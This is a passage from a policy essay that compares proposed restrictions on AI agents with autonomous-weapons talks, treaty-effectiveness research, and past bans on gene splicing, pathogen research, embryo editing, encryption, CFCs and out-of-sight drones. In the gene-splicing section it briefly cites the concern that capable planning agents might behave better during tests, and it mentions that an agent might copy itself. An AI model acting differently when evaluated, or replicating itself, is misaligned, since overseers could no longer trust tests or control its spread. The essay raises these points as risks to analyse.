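Autonomous weapons are the closest case to AI agents, because the dispute over them is also about how much a machine may do without a person's approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks targets by itself. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A remotely controlled drone does not count if a person selects the targets and decides to attack.

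Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 convention. A group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

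The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have two more years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" the rules, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

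About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. This opposition seems to have mattered more than the lack of a perfect definition, since the experts had already agreed on much of the content.

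Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as the opponents of mines did. They start with far more support than the mine ban had in 1995, when 14 countries backed it. In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty without the leading military powers would not restrain the countries most able to build these weapons. If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status matters little, getting those powers to accept some limits is more important than making the limits binding on everyone else.

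Verification would still be difficult because autonomy depends on software. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval on one flight and attack without it on the next. Public information does not show how involved people were in some past attacks.

### A review of 224 studies

Five weapons are a small sample, and a reason for each success or failure is easy to find afterwards. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), searching about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with one of the researchers.

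Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian problems and the sea had no significant intended effect overall, and a few may have done harm. For example, the researchers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Human rights treaties may fail because repressive governments sign them for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

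Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by many, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can accept them.

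These results are discouraging for a universal AI treaty and somewhat less so for an agreement with real penalties among a few countries. Because chip production is concentrated, suppliers could cut off chips to a country that broke the rules, which would be a much stronger penalty than losing an election for a seat on the OPCW's council.

The findings have considerable limits, though. A treaty may show no measurable effect because nobody has studied it well enough, and Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence. Enforcement might not be what makes a treaty work, since governments may accept sanctions only when they already intend to comply. A ban that stops a weapon from ever entering service also leaves little data for measuring its effect. The review excluded agreements between just two countries, so it does not cover the missile treaties or test the kind of bargain Krueger proposes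 as a first step.

The review is weak evidence against inspecting data centres because the researchers pooled treaties on very different subjects. Its result on transparency seems to conflict with the history of weapons inspections, but publishing a report on human rights is not much like letting foreign inspectors into a uranium plant.

### Where AI agents fit

The table shows how the five weapons and AI agents rate on Vaynman and Volpe's two features. They did not score mines, so the mine row uses their scores for conventional explosives. The laser row uses their scores for lasers in general, and the last row applies their forecast for military AI to agents.

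| Technology | Telling military from civilian uses | How widely used (armed forces / economy) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hard | Narrow / wide | Ban without inspections, and a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Hard | Narrow / wide | Ban with inspections, declared stockpiles destroyed, some later use |
| Nuclear weapons | Hard | Narrow / narrow | Conditional access with inspections, nine armed countries |
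| Blinding lasers | Easy | Wide / wide | Ban has held |
| Anti-personnel mines | Easy | Wide / wide | Large reductions, then withdrawals |
| AI agents | Hard | Wide / wide | No agreement |

The two features do not determine how a ban fares. Biological and chemical weapons have the same scores, yet governments accepted inspectors only for chemical weapons. Mines and blinding lasers also have matching scores, but only the laser ban has avoided withdrawals and widespread violations. Military value explains the difference between mines and lasers better than the two features do.

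Still, AI agents have the worst combination of traits in the table. An agent that attacks computer networks may use the same model and scaffolding as one that repairs them, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart might learn a company's most valuable secrets. A ban on civilian agents would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to tell one piece of office software from another. Agents also have great commercial and military value, and far more people can run one than can build a nuclear weapon.

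Large data centres are much harder to hide than agents, so governments could look for those instead. This would be consistent with Scharre and Lamberth's advice to control physical things. But from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a legal chatbot. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the chips or the software, which again raises the problem of secrets.

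Krueger's plan avoids this by forbidding the advanced chips altogether, but it would require countries to give up more than any of the five agreements did. Countries that gave up those weapons could still produce vaccines, pesticides, nuclear power, industrial lasers and mining explosives. Under Krueger's plan, they would lose most of the technology's civilian uses along with the dangerous ones.

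## How bans on civilian and scientific technologies have fared

The weapons bans mostly left civilian uses alone, but a ban on AI agents would take away something that companies and the public already use. Restrictions on technologies that people wanted for medicine, business or refrigeration are therefore in some ways a closer comparison. Some of these restrictions have lasted, some have become permit systems, and the United States largely gave up one because it had stopped working.

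### Gene splicing, from pause to permits

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They wanted to use it to study genes and later to make medicines. Few laboratories could do it at first, but the method was cheap and spreading quickly. Some researchers feared they might create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

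Scientists seem to have complied with the pause, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules graded by risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones needed stricter containment, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off-limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

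NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, which proved far less effective at infecting mice than the virus itself. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years, and in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk work. The new policy would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

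The biologists' moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause that gives people time to write conditions for resuming work. It is a weaker precedent for a long ban, since the biologists always meant to resume. They also had little money at stake, whereas AI companies have invested heavily in agents. Biologists could also learn a bacterium's risks from experiments, because it doesn't change its behavior when tested. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this is possible for the most capable planning agents, which might behave better during tests.

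### Dangerous pathogens and control through funding

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Some virologists want it because it might show which natural strains could start a pandemic. Working with the most dangerous pathogens takes a specialised laboratory, and much of the American research depends on federal money.

In 2011 two teams reported making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing such proposals individually, though only a handful reached it.

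The Covid-19 pandemic renewed concern about research on risky pathogens. A 2024 policy extended oversight to more experiments, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance. A year later President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order would "discourage subjective interpretation" of the rules, according to a White House statement in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

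The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it infect new species and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that merely might lead to such an outcome can get funding after an independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

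Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the new policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology also objects to the policy's broad definitions, which it expects to hinder the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson supports the policy and considers its breadth a strength, because no list could cover everything biologists might do.

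The disruption to research so far gives the critics some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. When the new policy came out, the flagged projects stayed paused under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) until the agency had set its own requirements.

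The Sanders-Casar bill would raise the same difficulty, because it too would ban work based on the abilities that result, which developers cannot always predict before a training run. A duty to stop and report an unexpected ability within 24 hours might work well for AI companies. But the federal government controls pathogen research largely by funding it, and the policy states that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take a new law. Private money funds nearly all frontier AI, so a government could not restrict it by withholding grants.

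### Children with edited genes

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Some couples want it to avoid passing on a disease. Many fertility clinics could probably attempt it by working with a laboratory that uses CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it.

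In the United States, nobody can lawfully run a trial with edited embryos without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Since 2015, Congress has effectively prohibited these trials by attaching a condition to the FDA's budget that stops it from considering applications for them.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists condemned the experiment, partly because there are safer ways to protect a baby from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence for such experiments to its criminal law.

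Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since, but companies have begun to prepare. By late 2025 the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman to study embryo editing, and said it would not start a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. Three professional associations called for a ten-year international moratorium.

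The ban has held well considering how many people could break it. One likely reason is that most couples at risk of passing on a disease have an alternative, since a clinic can test several embryos and implant one without the disease. Editing also offers no quick profit, and it can end a scientist's career. Agents are already profitable, so people have much stronger incentives to ignore disapproval. The results of a violation also differ. He Jiankui's experiment endangered three children, and the technique could not spread unless other people chose to use it, whereas a capable agent might copy itself.

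### Encryption software that had already spread

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. During the Cold War it mainly interested governments and banks, and American law treated it as a munition. By the 1990s software companies wanted to sell it worldwide for email and online shopping, and any competent programmer could write a strong version from published methods.

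Companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and the government readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take about 10²⁵ years. The limit was clear, but a programmer could exceed it by changing a few lines of code.

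In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code in a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 companies in 35 other countries were making about 800 encryption products, so US export controls mostly just reduced American companies' sales. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export ordinary encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review. Some reporting duties and bans on sales to certain countries remain.

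While the export controls lasted, they left many people abroad using browsers with weaker encryption keys. They also weakened security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which some software still supported.

Encryption is the best precedent for Krueger's claim that rules cannot be enforced once software is public. The comparison is close for scaffolding and small open-weight models, which people can also copy for almost nothing. It is weaker for the largest models, because the encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas a frontier model needs a data centre, and a developer cannot train a more powerful one by changing a few lines of code.

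### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that the chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The industry that made CFCs was fairly small, and the American company DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply.

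The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a ban that took effect in 1996 for those countries and in 2010 for developing ones, with exceptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Countries have eliminated almost 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

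Substitutes made the ban on CFCs much easier to accept, because other chemicals could keep food cold. DuPont opposed regulation for years, but it supported international limits from 1986 and then stood to sell the replacements. Some replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so a 2016 amendment is phasing those down too.

Trade rules gave reluctant countries a reason to join, because members stopped trading in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by keeping CFCs and earns $20 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain them. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, so it does better by joining once members buy more than half of those refrigerators. Each new member can add to the sales that countries outside the treaty lose, which gives them more reason to join.

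Some people still broke the ban on CFCs. Smugglers brought them into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

A similar trade rule could deny advanced chips to countries outside an AI treaty. But replacing AI agents would be harder than replacing CFCs. Tool AI can replace an agent when a customer wants an answer, but not when the customer wants work done without supervision. Violations would also be harder to detect, because air samples reveal CFCs wherever people release them, while no comparable instrument can detect a secret training run from the other side of the world.

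### Drones that fly out of sight

Businesses want drones that can deliver packages or inspect power lines without a person watching them, and many companies already make suitable aircraft. American rules have nearly prohibited such flights by requiring the pilot to keep the drone in view. The 2016 rule for commercial drones of up to 55 pounds made this a standard condition and allowed limited flights out of view under waivers and exemptions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that the requirement is a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

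In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing most of these individual decisions with a general permit system. Operators would need certification, and their drones would have to identify themselves remotely and be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, as Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains.

The agency missed Trump's February 2026 deadline for finishing the new rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to a government shutdown and partly to officials' wish not to tie the rule to technology that might soon be outdated. The final version has been under regulatory review since 10 July, and Congress has given the agency until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the agency issues the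 rule, the 2016 waiver system still applies.

A drone out of its pilot's sight is much like an agent at level 5, whose user only observes. The proposed conditions resemble some that Chan and colleagues want for agents, such as identifiers. Under one disputed provision, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some airspace, so permitting drones would shift duties onto other people. Websites could similarly have to accommodate agents once the law allows them. But nobody has the kind of authority over the internet that one agency has over American airspace, and an agent can look like an ordinary customer, while people can usually see or hear a drone.

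### How often people give up useful technologies

These six cases are weak evidence of how common restraint is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that restraint is ordinary. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists valuable ones that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

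Economic pressure can be weak even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

Grace also criticises the habit of treating any pressure as unlimited, which makes a rule that misses some projects, or a pause that cannot last forever, seem useless. This is a fair warning about both Krueger's dismissal of rules on use and Ball's dismissal of bans. Her argument is less reassuring if a single missed project could be catastrophic. Grace answers that people have no reason to build a machine they expect to destroy them. This helps only if the people building AI share that expectation, and she concedes that they may be determined to get it wrong.

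AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them. The group has investigated three of them and regards the others, including CFCs and human genetic engineering, as plausible but unexamined.

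AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering could reduce global warming by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, and safety regulation has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics committees rarely allow these trials, partly because they are blamed for bad approvals but seldom for harmful refusals.

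The nuclear case bears directly on Krueger's distinction between development and deployment. New technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. If costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles, three doublings cut them by nearly half. Rules that stopped utilities from building plants therefore also slowed improvements in design. Limits on selling agents could slow AI development in the same way, because companies learn from their customers and use the revenue for research. AI Impacts is very unsure how much such limits would help, since developers may be able to build dangerous systems with little outside deployment. The growing use of agents within AI companies strengthens that doubt.

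AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no company could collect more than a small part of the trillions of dollars it would be worth, and it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more from an earlier vaccine. AI companies expect to keep a good share of the value they create, and they can earn it sooner. Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, also wrote the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. A commenter on it notes that a company can train and deploy a model within a year, and expects it to be harder to win support for restricting AI than for restricting nuclear power.

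### Technologies nobody remembers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. When he described it in an online comment, it contained about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of technologies that many people at the time considered inevitable. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, and nobody put nuclear-powered aircraft into service.

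Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because they hear far more about weapons that treaties failed to stop than about weapons that nobody built. Even when historians find an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked.

It is also possible to overstate the role of safety concerns when a technology is abandoned or delayed. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas includes electric cars, which lost the American market early in the 20th century, and he partly attributes this to drivers who considered petrol cars more masculine. The limits of early batteries are at least as good an explanation. Some English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them, so nobody chose that delay for safety reasons.

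Suppose people seriously tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 40. If historians remember 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, they will know of 54 failures and 12 successes, and will estimate a success rate of 18% instead of the true 40%. If a researcher looking for restraint then counts another 60 projects as successes, though engineers dropped them because they did not work or nobody wanted them, the estimate rises to 57%, which is too high.

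These collections are therefore good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, since a few solid cases are enough to refute it, but they don't reliably show how likely a particular ban is to succeed. Restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took years to develop without profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

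### Why some bans lasted

The six cases differ most in how much people wanted the technology, whether a substitute could satisfy them, how many could supply it, and how easily others could detect violations.

| Technology | Demand | Substitute | Able to supply it | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High | Few | Few laboratories at first | Moderate | Pause replaced by graded rules |
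| Gain-of-function research | Low outside science | Other research methods | Specialised laboratories | Moderate, through grants | Pause, reviews, then a funding ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Low so far | Embryo testing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low before a birth | Ban has mostly held |
| Strong encryption | High and rising | None as secure | Any good programmer | Low | Controls largely abandoned |
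| CFCs | High for their uses | Other chemicals | A fairly small industry | High | Ban has held, with some cheating |
| Drones out of sight | High | Crewed aircraft, drones in sight | Many companies | High | Waivers, with general permits proposed |

Demand seems to matter most, but it does not decide the outcome alone. CFCs were very useful, and the ban lasted because buyers could get the same results without them. When people wanted a technology and had no good substitute, the prohibition did not last. The prohibition on gene splicing was replaced by rules that officials could enforce because the laboratories depended on grants. The government could not enforce comparable rules on encryption because the software was already on computers around the world.

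Many people could have broken the ban on edited babies, but it survived, probably because few wanted to break it. Visibility helped most after a violation, when scientists could trace CFCs to a region or officials could identify He Jiankui. Comparing six well-known cases cannot prove any of this, and some causes overlap. A ban on pathogen research might have met much stronger resistance if the research had been profitable.

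Ordinary agents look most like encryption. People already want them, and supervised tools are only a partial substitute. Many people can assemble an agent, and outsiders often cannot tell that it is running. A ban on frontier training would be more like the ban on CFCs, because a few suppliers make the essential equipment. However, inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden training from permitted work, whereas they can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, as AI Impacts notes.

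Bans also differ in how much cheating they can withstand. The ozone layer kept recovering despite years of illegal CFC production because the damage depended on the total amount released. Most harm from shopping or coding agents probably adds up in the same way, so a rule that most people obey would prevent most of it. If one very capable system could cause a catastrophe, a ban on building it would have to work much better than any of these six restrictions did.
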